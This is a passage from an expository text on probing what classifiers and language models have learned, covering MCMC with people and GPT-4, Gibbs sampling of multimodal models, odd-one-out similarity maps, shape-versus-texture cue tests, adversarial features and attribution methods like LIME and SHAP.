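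Noise can also miss a category entirely. Borji and Lin submitted a million noise images to several networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The most successful templates, from a network called ResNet152, classified 0.18% of real photographs correctly, against 0.1% for guessing, and the network assigned no noise images to 564 of its classes. The noise images were also much smaller than the photographs these networks had trained on, which probably lowered the accuracy. Structured noise can be more efficient. When Borji and Lin built noise from the wave-like patterns that make up the training digits, the templates' accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5%, and with noise from a briefly trained image generator, about 100 stimuli were enough for a template. For small colour photographs, though, structured noise did slightly worse than plain noise. It also adds an assumption, since noise made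 from pieces of digits tends to average into something digit-like.

Even a perfect template describes the border between two categories, not what typical members look like. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) show in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* that two different pairs of categories can produce identical answers. Suppose ripe fruit cluster around +1 on some scale and unripe fruit around −1, both with variance 1. An observer who answers "ripe" in proportion to its probability does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) for a fruit at x. If the centres move to +2 and −2 and the variance rises to 2, that probability stays the same at every x, so no number of such answers can locate the centres.

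### Markov chains with people

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) introduced a different question that does bear on typical members. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. The algorithm keeps a current state x, proposes a random change to it, x′, and uses an acceptance rule to determine whether x′ replaces x. Sanborn and Griffiths had a person make this choice. For example, a participant sees two animal figures and picks the one that is the giraffe. That figure becomes the current state, and the computer proposes a new variation on it.

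The method treats a category as a matter of degree. Each possible object x has a value p(x), which is high for typical members and low for poor ones. The assumption is that the person picks the proposed object with probability

p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x))

If the current figure has p = 0.2 and the proposed one has p = 0.6, the person picks the proposed figure with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the two figures swapped roles, the probability of moving would be 0.25. Suppose the chain spends time on the two figures in the ratio 0.2 to 0.6. Moves from the first to the second then occur at a rate proportional to 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and moves back at a rate proportional to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. These flows cancel, so the ratio stays the same. This holds for every pair of objects, provided the computer is as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′. After enough steps, the chain therefore visits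 objects in proportion to p. The investigator discards the early steps and keeps the rest as samples.

A system that returns only hard labels can't compare two inputs, but an investigator can still run a chain with it by setting p to 1 for every input the sorter labels "ripe" and 0 for every other input. From a ripe starting point, the chain accepts half of the proposed moves to other ripe inputs and none of the moves to unripe ones. In the long run, it samples evenly from the ripe inputs it can reach. If the inputs are raw pixels, most of these might be noise.

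People do not always choose in proportion to p. Sanborn and colleagues also consider a person who chooses in proportion to p^γ, for some γ above 1, and so favors the better figure more strongly. With γ = 2, the person in the example picks the better figure with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9, and the chain visits it nine times as often as the other instead of three times. The ranking of examples stays the same, but the category looks narrower than it is, and γ can't be inferred from the choices alone. By contrast, if the person sometimes keeps the current figure without looking, the chain slows down but ends up with the same distribution.

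Sanborn and colleagues first tried the method on categories they had taught people, such as fish of certain heights, and it recovered the differences between them. They then asked eight people about giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, using stick figures with nine adjustable measurements. Each person made 999 choices per animal. On average, the samples for one animal took up between 0.002% and 0.006% of the space of possible figures, so random figures would almost never have shown a recognisable animal. An earlier experiment asked people to name the animal in figures from a narrower range, and only 0.4% of the chain's samples fell within that range.

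As a check, 80 new people compared the average figure from the chains with the average figure from a naming task. They preferred the chain's giraffe 99% of the time, its horse 73% and its dog 69%, but its cat only 25%. The samples also predicted the original participants' names for figures only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The naming task used figures from a narrow range that contained few of the samples, which may explain some of this.

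### From people to GPT-4

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, put a language model in the participant's place. They asked GPT-4 about the colours of six things: chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. GPT-4 did not see colours. It received three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness, and Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of questioning it:

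- Direct prompting asked for the three numbers outright.
- Direct sampling offered a random colour and asked whether it matched the object.
- The Markov chain offered two colours and asked which was the better match. Nine times out of ten the new colour was a small change to the current one, and otherwise it was random.
- Gibbs sampling hid one of the three numbers and asked GPT-4 to fill it in, then moved on to the next number.

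Each run lasted 500 steps. Zhu and colleagues ran each of the three sampling methods four times from different starting points, giving 2,000 samples per method. They compared the results with colours that people had chosen with sliders in an earlier experiment. The distances below range from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap.

| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Markov chain | Gibbs sampling |
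|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The Markov chain came closest to people for four of the six objects, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods, in which each question depends on earlier answers, beat static ones. But the chain's average distance from people was still 0.91, compared with 0.95 or 0.96 for the other three methods. Even the best method for grass produced colours that hardly overlapped with the human ones.

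Some of this distance must be sampling error. Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 1,800 bins and computed the distances from chains of 500 samples. If a category were spread evenly over 500 bins, two independent samples of 500 colours from it would be about 0.4 apart by the printed formula, or 0.63 with the square root that the usual definition includes. The error would be smaller for narrower categories. The human data also came from a different procedure, which averaged five people's slider settings at each step, and averaging tends to remove unusual colours.

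The comparison favours whichever method makes GPT-4 look most like people. If GPT-4's colour categories differ from human ones, a method that recovered them faithfully could score worse than one that didn't. The table is reasonable evidence that the way of asking matters, but not that GPT-4 has human-like colour categories or that the chain found the categories it does have.

GPT-4 also may not have chosen in proportion to p. Zhu and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1. At that setting, a model picks each answer with the probability it has computed. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect as γ = 2, and at a temperature near zero the chain would mostly move to a good example and stay close to it. But temperature 1 guarantees the right distribution only if the computed probabilities follow the ratio rule, which the experiment assumes.

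### Chains of pictures

Later work has tested newer models than GPT-4 and used pictures instead of colour codes. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. They used an image generator with ten sliders for each type of picture, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses" for faces. At every step, the generator drew the current picture and a version with one slider moved to a random position, and the model chose the picture that better fitted a word such as "trustworthy". Cherep and colleagues ran ten chains of 2,000 steps for each of 23 words on each model. They had first considered letting the models set the sliders themselves, but the models tended to swing back and forth or take tiny steps.

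A slider whose position doesn't matter should have a median of about 0.5. For "intelligent", the eyeglasses slider's median ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across the four models. For "fun", the smiling slider's median ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. More troublingly, the "East Asian" slider's median was below 0.5 in all four models for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", with a low of 0.16 for "attractive" in Gemini 3 Flash.

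Cherep and colleagues compared the chains with more direct tests, in which the models rated single pictures from 1 to 10 or chose between two pictures that differed in one slider. The direct tests gave results closer to no preference. They take this as a sign that the chains expose associations that direct prompting hides. But the direct tests also leave the other nine sliders wherever they happened to start, while the chain gradually moves them towards settings the model prefers. An effect that appears only in combination with other features would therefore show up in the chain and mostly vanish in the direct tests, even if direct prompting hid nothing.

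The size of a preference is harder to interpret than its direction. Gemini 3 Flash produced the most extreme medians, which could mean that it has stronger associations or that it chooses more decisively, like the person with γ = 2. The chain can't separate these explanations because preference strength and decisiveness appear in the formula only as a product.

Many of the chains also found very little. For "breakable", none of the four models had a median above 0.54 on the translucent slider, although glass is an obvious example of a breakable material. Perhaps the models don't connect translucency with breakability, but it seems at least as likely that the slider made objects translucent without making them look like glass. Cherep and colleagues describe their results as properties of the generator, the sliders and the model together. A feature the generator can't draw will never appear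 in the recovered category.

The same acceptance rule has uses beyond the study of categories. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) uses it to extract a language model's background knowledge as synthetic data.

When a system returns probabilities, an investigator may not need a chain at all. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, study the preferences that a model brings to a question before it considers the evidence. For each prompt i they record the logarithms of the ratios between the answers' probabilities, yᵢ, and assume that

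yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

where u is a preference that all the prompts share and δᵢ is the evidence in that particular prompt. Under their assumptions, the best estimate after m prompts works out as

u = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + k)

with a constant k that pulls the estimate slightly towards no preference. With many prompts, this is simply the average answer after subtracting the evidence. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide how much evidence each prompt contains, and any mistake goes straight into u.

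Cheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty in one test by using prompts with no evidence. They gave small language models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted each letter along the alphabet, from 0 to 25 places. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured some shifts, and these varied between models. Cheng and colleagues stress that u summarises behaviour and is not something the model stores. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) takes the same view of the preferences it elicits. It found that, across three model families and three subject areas, these preferences depended more on the choice of model than on prompt design, so they are probably not just effects of wording.

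### Asking about every point

If the inputs vary in only two ways, an investigator can skip the sampling and ask about every point on a grid. In August 2025 one experimenter did this with the surface of the Earth. For each pair of coordinates, a language model had to say whether the location was land or water. A grid with points 2 degrees apart has 180 × 90 = 16,200 locations, each of which took a separate question. Where a system returned probabilities, the experimenter computed

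P("Land") / (P("Land") + P("Water"))

and used the result as the brightness of one pixel in a map. Where it didn't, the experimenter usually asked each question four times and took the share of "Land" answers. This is cheap but coarse. A location with a true probability of 90% will look like certain land about two times in three.

The maps changed with the size of the model. The smallest in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with 500 million parameters, labelled the whole planet as land. At 1.5 billion parameters, some structure appeared in the north-east. At 7 billion, the Americas and Oceania were separate from Eurasia, but only as smooth blobs with no coastal detail. Larger models produced recognisable continents, and some of the largest produced quite good coastlines.

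The experimenter argued that the blobs were evidence against simple memorisation. A model that had stored a list of places should show bright spots around cities, since texts mention cities far more often than empty countryside. Smooth blobs suggest instead that the model treats nearby coordinates alike. Critics replied that the training text probably contained large tables of coordinates, so the maps might show only which patterns from those tables had survived. The two views are not far apart. A model could learn from tables and still end up with a compressed map, and outputs alone won't show what form the map takes inside the model. (Activation probes for latitude and longitude address that question.)

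Further training could change the map drastically. The chat version of one OpenAI model produced a much starker map, with more land, than the version without the extra chat training. One suggested explanation was that chat training had done something like turning up the contrast and brightness of a photograph. Multiplying the log-odds of "Land" by five, for example, turns 60% into 88% and 40% into 12%, so uncertain regions become nearly black or white. If nothing else had changed, both maps would rank locations from most to least land-like in the same order, which would be easy to check. Further training did not always have this effect. A version of DeepSeek-V3 trained for mathematical proofs produced nearly the same map as the original, while a Qwen model trained for programming did much worse than its general-purpose counterpart.

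The most important objection was that the grid underestimates the models' geographical knowledge. In 2023 another user had asked GPT-4 to write code that draws individual countries, and some of the drawings seemed to show more geography than the grid did. A person may likewise know the world map well and still struggle to say what lies at 15° north, 12° east. The grid measures how a model sorts coordinates into land and water, which is a valid learned category but only one way geographical knowledge can appear in the output. The drawings also depended on the request, since one produced a shapeless Australia and another showed more knowledge of where things in Australia were.

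The number of questions a grid needs also grows quickly. Halving the spacing on the globe raises it from 16,200 to 64,800. A grid for the nine measurements of the stick figures, with only ten values for each, would need a billion questions.

### The odd one out

All the methods so far describe one category, or one pair of categories, at a time. The odd-one-out task is designed to measure the similarities from which many categories might arise. The participant sees three objects, with no category named, and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if it is wine, milk may go with the wine.

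To turn such choices into a map of similarities, the investigator gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, x_i·x_j. The model then assumes that the participant keeps objects i and j together, and rejects k, with probability

exp(x_i·x_j) / (exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k))

Suppose each object has just two numbers, one for food and one for drink, with tomato at (2, 0), milk at (1, 1), wine at (1, 2) and table at (0, 0). When table is the third object, tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs 0, so tomato and milk stay together with probability 0.79. When wine replaces table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3 and the other pairs 2, so the same numbers for tomato and milk now give a probability of only 0.21 that those two stay together, and 0.58 that milk and wine do.

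The investigator starts with random numbers, and a computer adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large numbers pushes most of them to zero, so each object has only a few properties. In a large study of this kind published in 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues used photographs of 1,854 objects and found 49 dimensions, most of which people could easily name. A later, larger set of human judgements gave 66 dimensions.

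Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to ChatGPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using the photographs. They collected 4.7 million judgements from each model, or 0.44% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, and fitted 66 dimensions to match the number used for the human judgements.

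| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling for such predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category (guessing: about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The ceiling exists because participants don't always give the same answer to the same triplet. For the last row, Du and colleagues took 1,112 objects from 18 categories, such as furniture, vehicles and food, and assigned each object to the category whose average list of numbers was nearest to the object's own. Neither the question nor the fitting used these categories, so the result is good evidence that the categories play a part in the models' choices.

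The models' dimensions differed somewhat from people's. Only the human choices gave dimensions for red, white and black, while the models had separate dimensions for finer groups, such as vegetables and headwear. In one example, people picked the odd one out by its redness, while ChatGPT-3.5 seemed to choose by whether the objects were protective. This difference is unsurprising, since the model worked from descriptions of the objects instead of seeing them.

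The choices alone can't determine which directions count as "food" or "red", because rotating all the lists of numbers together leaves every x_i·x_j, and so every predicted choice, unchanged. The ban on negative numbers and the penalty on large ones remove most of this freedom and do seem to give directions that people can name, but they are assumptions about what a tidy description looks like. Du and colleagues refitted the numbers twenty times and mostly found the same dimensions, which shows that the fitting is stable but not that the model being tested uses those dimensions.

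The dimensions also depend on what people are asked to judge. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used photographs of 200 materials instead of objects, and 1.8 million judgements gave 36 dimensions, many of them about texture and shine. Photographs of concrete objects can't reveal a dimension that separates promises from threats. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on Hebart's study, Riesenhuber (2020) notes that the study covered only concrete things and suggests extending it to abstract ones.

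Different tasks may also give different maps for the same model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares maps from odd-one-out choices with maps from lists of features and ratings of pairs. The language model's odd-one-out map accounted for 80% of the variation in the human odd-one-out map, but only 69% of the variation in human ratings of pairs. For the map from the model's feature lists, the figures were 78% and 89%. The paper concludes that answers to the different tasks are consistent with each other in people but not in the model. If so, an odd-one-out map describes how a model does the odd-one-out task, and it would be risky to assume that the model sorts objects the same way in other tasks.

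An investigator with white-box access can build the same kind of map without asking any questions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) does this for an image network by comparing the activations in its second-to-last layer. In each of 20 million triplets of objects, the two with the most similar activations count as the pair and the third as the odd one out.

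Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on open models by calculating the similarities among 48 objects, first from each model's choices and then from its activations. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images, so those based on activations accounted for about 30% and 14% of the variation in those based on choices. The similarities based on choices were closer to people's, by a wide margin for Qwen2-VL (0.70 against 0.42) and a narrow one for Llama 3.1 (0.51 against 0.49).

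Du and colleagues take these results as support for using choices to study closed models. The correlations are rather low if the aim is to learn about the activations, but they may understate how closely the choices and activations are related. Du and colleagues read only one layer of each model, and a different layer might have matched the choices better. For Qwen2-VL, the layer they read was in the part that processes images, before any language processing.

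## Changing one cue at a time

In the picture chains, all ten sliders could move, so the results described combinations of features. A controlled experiment tests one feature, or cue, at a time. The investigator submits two versions of an input that differ only in that cue and compares the outputs. Any difference between the outputs must then come from the cue.

Classifiers suit this method better than people do. A patient in a drug trial either gets the drug or doesn't, so doctors never see both outcomes for the same patient and have to compare group averages. A classifier with fixed weights and no memory can be given both versions of one photograph, and the difference between its outputs is the causal effect of the cue for that photograph. Changing only one cue is hard, because painting a green strawberry red may also change its brightness or hide its seeds. Researchers have also used this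 method with birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds and with sentences submitted to moderation systems.

### Two cues and their interaction

To test two cues, the investigator needs all four combinations. Suppose the fruit sorter gives these probabilities for "ripe", where the columns refer to the signs of ripeness other than colour:

| | Ripe | Unripe | Effect of ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|
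| Red | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Green | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Effect of redness | 0.80 | 0.15 | |

Redness adds 0.80 when the fruit is ripe but only 0.15 when it is unripe. The difference, 0.65, is the interaction. If it were zero, each cue would add the same amount regardless of the other.

The interaction is easy to miss without the full table. An investigator who starts with a green, unripe fruit and changes one cue at a time finds gains of 0.15 and 0.10, and would expect about 0.30 for a red, ripe fruit instead of 0.95. One who starts with the red, ripe fruit finds losses of 0.80 and 0.75, which add up to more than the original 0.95. Testing every combination solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly, and ten two-valued cues require 1,024.

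Hard labels make the results harder to interpret. Take the mixed rule from the first table of strawberries and apples, which outputs "ripe" if 0.7r + 0.3s is above 0.5. Let s be 0.9 for ripe fruit and 0.1 for unripe fruit, and vary how far apart the two colours are:

| Redness of the two colours | Redder, ripe | Redder, unripe | Greener, ripe | Greener, unripe | What the labels suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
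| 0.9 and 0.1 | ripe | ripe | unripe | unripe | only redness matters |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | ripe | unripe | ripe | unripe | only ripeness matters |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | ripe | unripe | unripe | unripe | both are necessary |

The rule is the same in every row, and its score has no interaction terms. A cue test therefore measures the effect of a particular change in a cue, so a comparison between two cues depends on how strongly the investigator varied each one.

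### A cat with an elephant's skin

Researchers have long disputed whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied this question in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little texture. But networks often do badly on kinds of pictures they have not trained on, so this result didn't show that they needed texture.

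Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which the two cues disagreed. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four networks had classified correctly, and used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories. The score was the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

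shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape share was 95.9%. The networks' shares were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling classes apart, its shape share rose to 81%. The preference for texture was therefore not a fixed property of the network's design.

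*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test favoured texture for networks and shape for people. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. It also carried colour and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

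A forced choice also doesn't measure how much a network depends on each cue. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and a cat's outline gives "cat" 10 points while elephant skin gives "elephant" 11. The network answers "elephant" for every conflict picture, so its shape share is 0%. Yet it still recognizes the cat in an ordinary photograph with the fur smoothed away, because the outline gives "cat" 10 points and no other cue favors a different answer. If the elephant skin covered half as much of the conflict picture and gave half as many points, the same network would have a shape share of 100%.

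Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the shape of an ear. They smoothed out texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs under these conditions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

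| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied mainly on local shape, not texture. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the alterations were not equally strong. By their own measures, this kind of smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while 6-by-6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost far more accuracy if smoothing had removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates sharp false edges where the pieces meet. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that modern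 training made the same network design much less dependent on intact local shape.

The two studies also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word for fine surface detail and repeated patterns. A network that recognises medium-sized fragments but makes little use of their arrangement would produce both sets of results. It would often label the picture an elephant because it is full of elephant fragments. It would also still recognise images shuffled in pieces 75 pixels wide, but not in pieces 37 pixels wide, which cut through the fragments.

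Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape share as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. They also object to limiting the networks' answers to a few categories. When convolutional networks could use all their labels on the conflict pictures, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, on average. With restricted labels, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. The shape share calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40%.

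Kim and colleagues propose presenting shape and texture in separate pictures and recording how high the correct label ranks among all 1,000. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference: its texture share was 49%, compared with 77% on the conflict pictures. But they took the shapes from ten classes with distinctive shapes and the textures from ten other classes with distinctive textures, so the balance depends partly on their choice of classes. They also validated the test by checking that it gave the expected results for various training methods, an approach that favours tests that agree with existing beliefs.

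How much a network depends on a cue also varies with the task. In other experiments, Burgert and colleagues found that medical image classifiers depended more on colour, and satellite image classifiers more on texture, than classifiers of everyday photographs did.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for inputs very unlike ordinary photographs. Their program altered pictures at random, submitted them to a network and kept any version that scored higher for some class than the best so far. This method requires only the network's scores. They tested a network that misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits. In under 50 rounds, the program produced pictures that looked like static to people but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

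AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, static reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Pictures with symmetrical and repeating patterns worked better, reaching a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. Some of these pictures contained recognisable clues, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and orange on blue for "starfish". Removing extra copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up distinctive features regardless of whether they formed an object.

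Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training. A classifier learns to separate its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond the training examples. The mixed rule, for instance, labels anything red enough "ripe", including a fire engine. Fifteen rounds of retraining with fooling pictures as a separate class did not make the digit network any harder to fool. One round lowered AlexNet's median confidence in new fooling pictures from 88% to 12%, partly because it had learned to recognise the picture generator's style.

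People may see some of the same clues as the network. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned pictures, each with the network's label and a random alternative. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement depended heavily on the alternatives. For example, the network labelled a picture containing a glowing orange curve "volcano". The other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing orange curve. Across ten pictures with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People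 could see features that narrowed down the options, but the same features made the network more than 99% confident in one class out of 1,000.

The meaningless pictures belong to the learned category, as C(y) defines it, if X includes them. An investigator can reasonably leave them out of X when the only goal is to predict labels in the packing house, but not when people might deliberately submit strange pictures. The pictures may also help explain how the network labels ordinary inputs. If red stitching is enough to produce the label "baseball", the network probably uses it on real baseballs too, and an investigator can check by erasing the stitching from photographs of baseballs.

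### Features that people cannot see

A cue test covers only the cues someone thinks to vary, and a classifier may use others that no person would notice. Suppose that each of a photograph's 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than some baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the fruit is ripe, and 0.01 darker if it is unripe. If each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, nobody could see the difference. But the average over all pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.25/√10,000 = 0.0025, so it separates ripe from unripe fruit almost perfectly. Darkening every pixel by just 0.02 is enough to make ripe fruit look unripe by this measure.

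Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such features useful but non-robust. Let the true class y be +1 or −1, and let h(x) be the value of a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

average of y·h(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

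average of min over δ of y·h(x + δ) > 0

In the example, the average is about 0.97 without an adversary. If the adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.02, the average falls to about −0.97.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one very slightly, so that a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the photograph with that wrong class. In one version of the experiment, the old class determined the new one, so that, for example, every dog might become a "cat". To a person, the altered photographs look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A new network trained on them still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that had learned from the visible features would do worse, since it would label dogs as cats. The new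 network must therefore have learned from the tiny alterations. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, though a little of this may come from visible features. Normal training gave 95.3%.

This is strong evidence that non-robust features predict the class in new photographs and that networks learn them, but it doesn't show that every tiny alteration that fools a network relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are tied to patterns people can see, while others are artefacts of the dataset.

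If a feature of this kind determines labels, it belongs in any complete description of the decision rule, but it may not belong to the intended category. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them. A packing house might welcome an invisible pattern that reliably indicated ripeness. But a pattern that came from the camera would be a spurious cue, like the lamps in the grue example, and would fail as soon as someone replaced the camera.

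### Race from X-rays

In one medical imaging study, researchers established what a classifier can do but not how. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. They used the same kind of score as Herrnstein and colleagues used for their pigeons, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from collections not used in training.

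Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue. They first checked whether the networks might be using some known difference between the groups:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55.
- Diagnoses alone gave scores between 0.52 and 0.61.
- A combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65.
- Scores stayed around 0.95 after the researchers removed the bright pixels that show bone density.

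Altering the images was no more conclusive. The networks still did well on quite blurred images, and on images filtered to leave only fine detail, even when people could no longer make out any anatomy in the filtered images. They still did better than guessing at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels. When Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-rays into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image.

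The results for the nine squares show why removing one part at a time can fail. If each square contains enough information for a correct answer, removing any one of them has no effect, because the other eight remain. The nine tests would then suggest that no part of the image matters, although the network uses only those parts. In the terms of the fruit table, this is an extreme interaction, which the investigator can detect only by removing several parts together or testing one part alone.

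The filter experiments show only that filtered images still contain information about race, because the models Gichoya and colleagues describe were trained on those images. A network trained on complete images may use different information. The study also does not show that a network trained to detect disease uses race in its diagnoses.

Predictions from other kinds of scan may have simpler explanations. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports less accurate predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart, and attributes the accuracy they did have to known differences between the groups of patients. This explanation may not apply to X-rays, because Gichoya and colleagues tested several such differences there and found them too weak to explain the predictions.

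### Explaining a single label

Sometimes the investigator wants to know why a classifier gave one particular input its label. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, answers this by fitting a simple rule to the classifier's behaviour near that input. It divides a photograph into k pieces and creates many versions with some of the pieces hidden. For each version, zᵢ is 1 if piece i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME submits the versions, records the probabilities p(z) and chooses the weights w that minimise

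Σ π(z) · [p(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ)]²

where π(z) is larger for versions that are closer to the original. The weight wᵢ then estimates how much piece i contributes to the label. The full method also limits the number of pieces in the explanation so that people can read it.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It considers every order in which someone could add the pieces to an empty picture, and averages how much each piece raises the probability when added. In the fruit table, adding redness first raises the probability by 0.15 and adding it after ripeness raises it by 0.80, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.475. Ripeness gets (0.10 + 0.75)/2 = 0.425. These two values and the starting probability of 0.05 add up to 0.95, the probability with both cues present.

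A LIME fit that weights all four versions equally also produces 0.475 and 0.425. In both cases the two numbers include the interaction of 0.65 without showing it separately. A sorter in which redness always added 0.475 and ripeness always added 0.425 would get the same explanation, although it would give a red, unripe fruit a probability of 0.525 instead of 0.20. The linear fit misses each of the four probabilities by about 0.16, which is a sign of the interaction, but an investigator who looks only at the weights won't see this error.

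Shapley values account for redundancy better than removing one piece at a time. If any one of nine squares is enough for the label, each square gets a value of 1/9, instead of the zero it would get from being removed alone. However, an exact calculation for 20 pieces needs up to 2^20 queries, or about a million, so in practice investigators rely on samples.

### Hiding whole concepts

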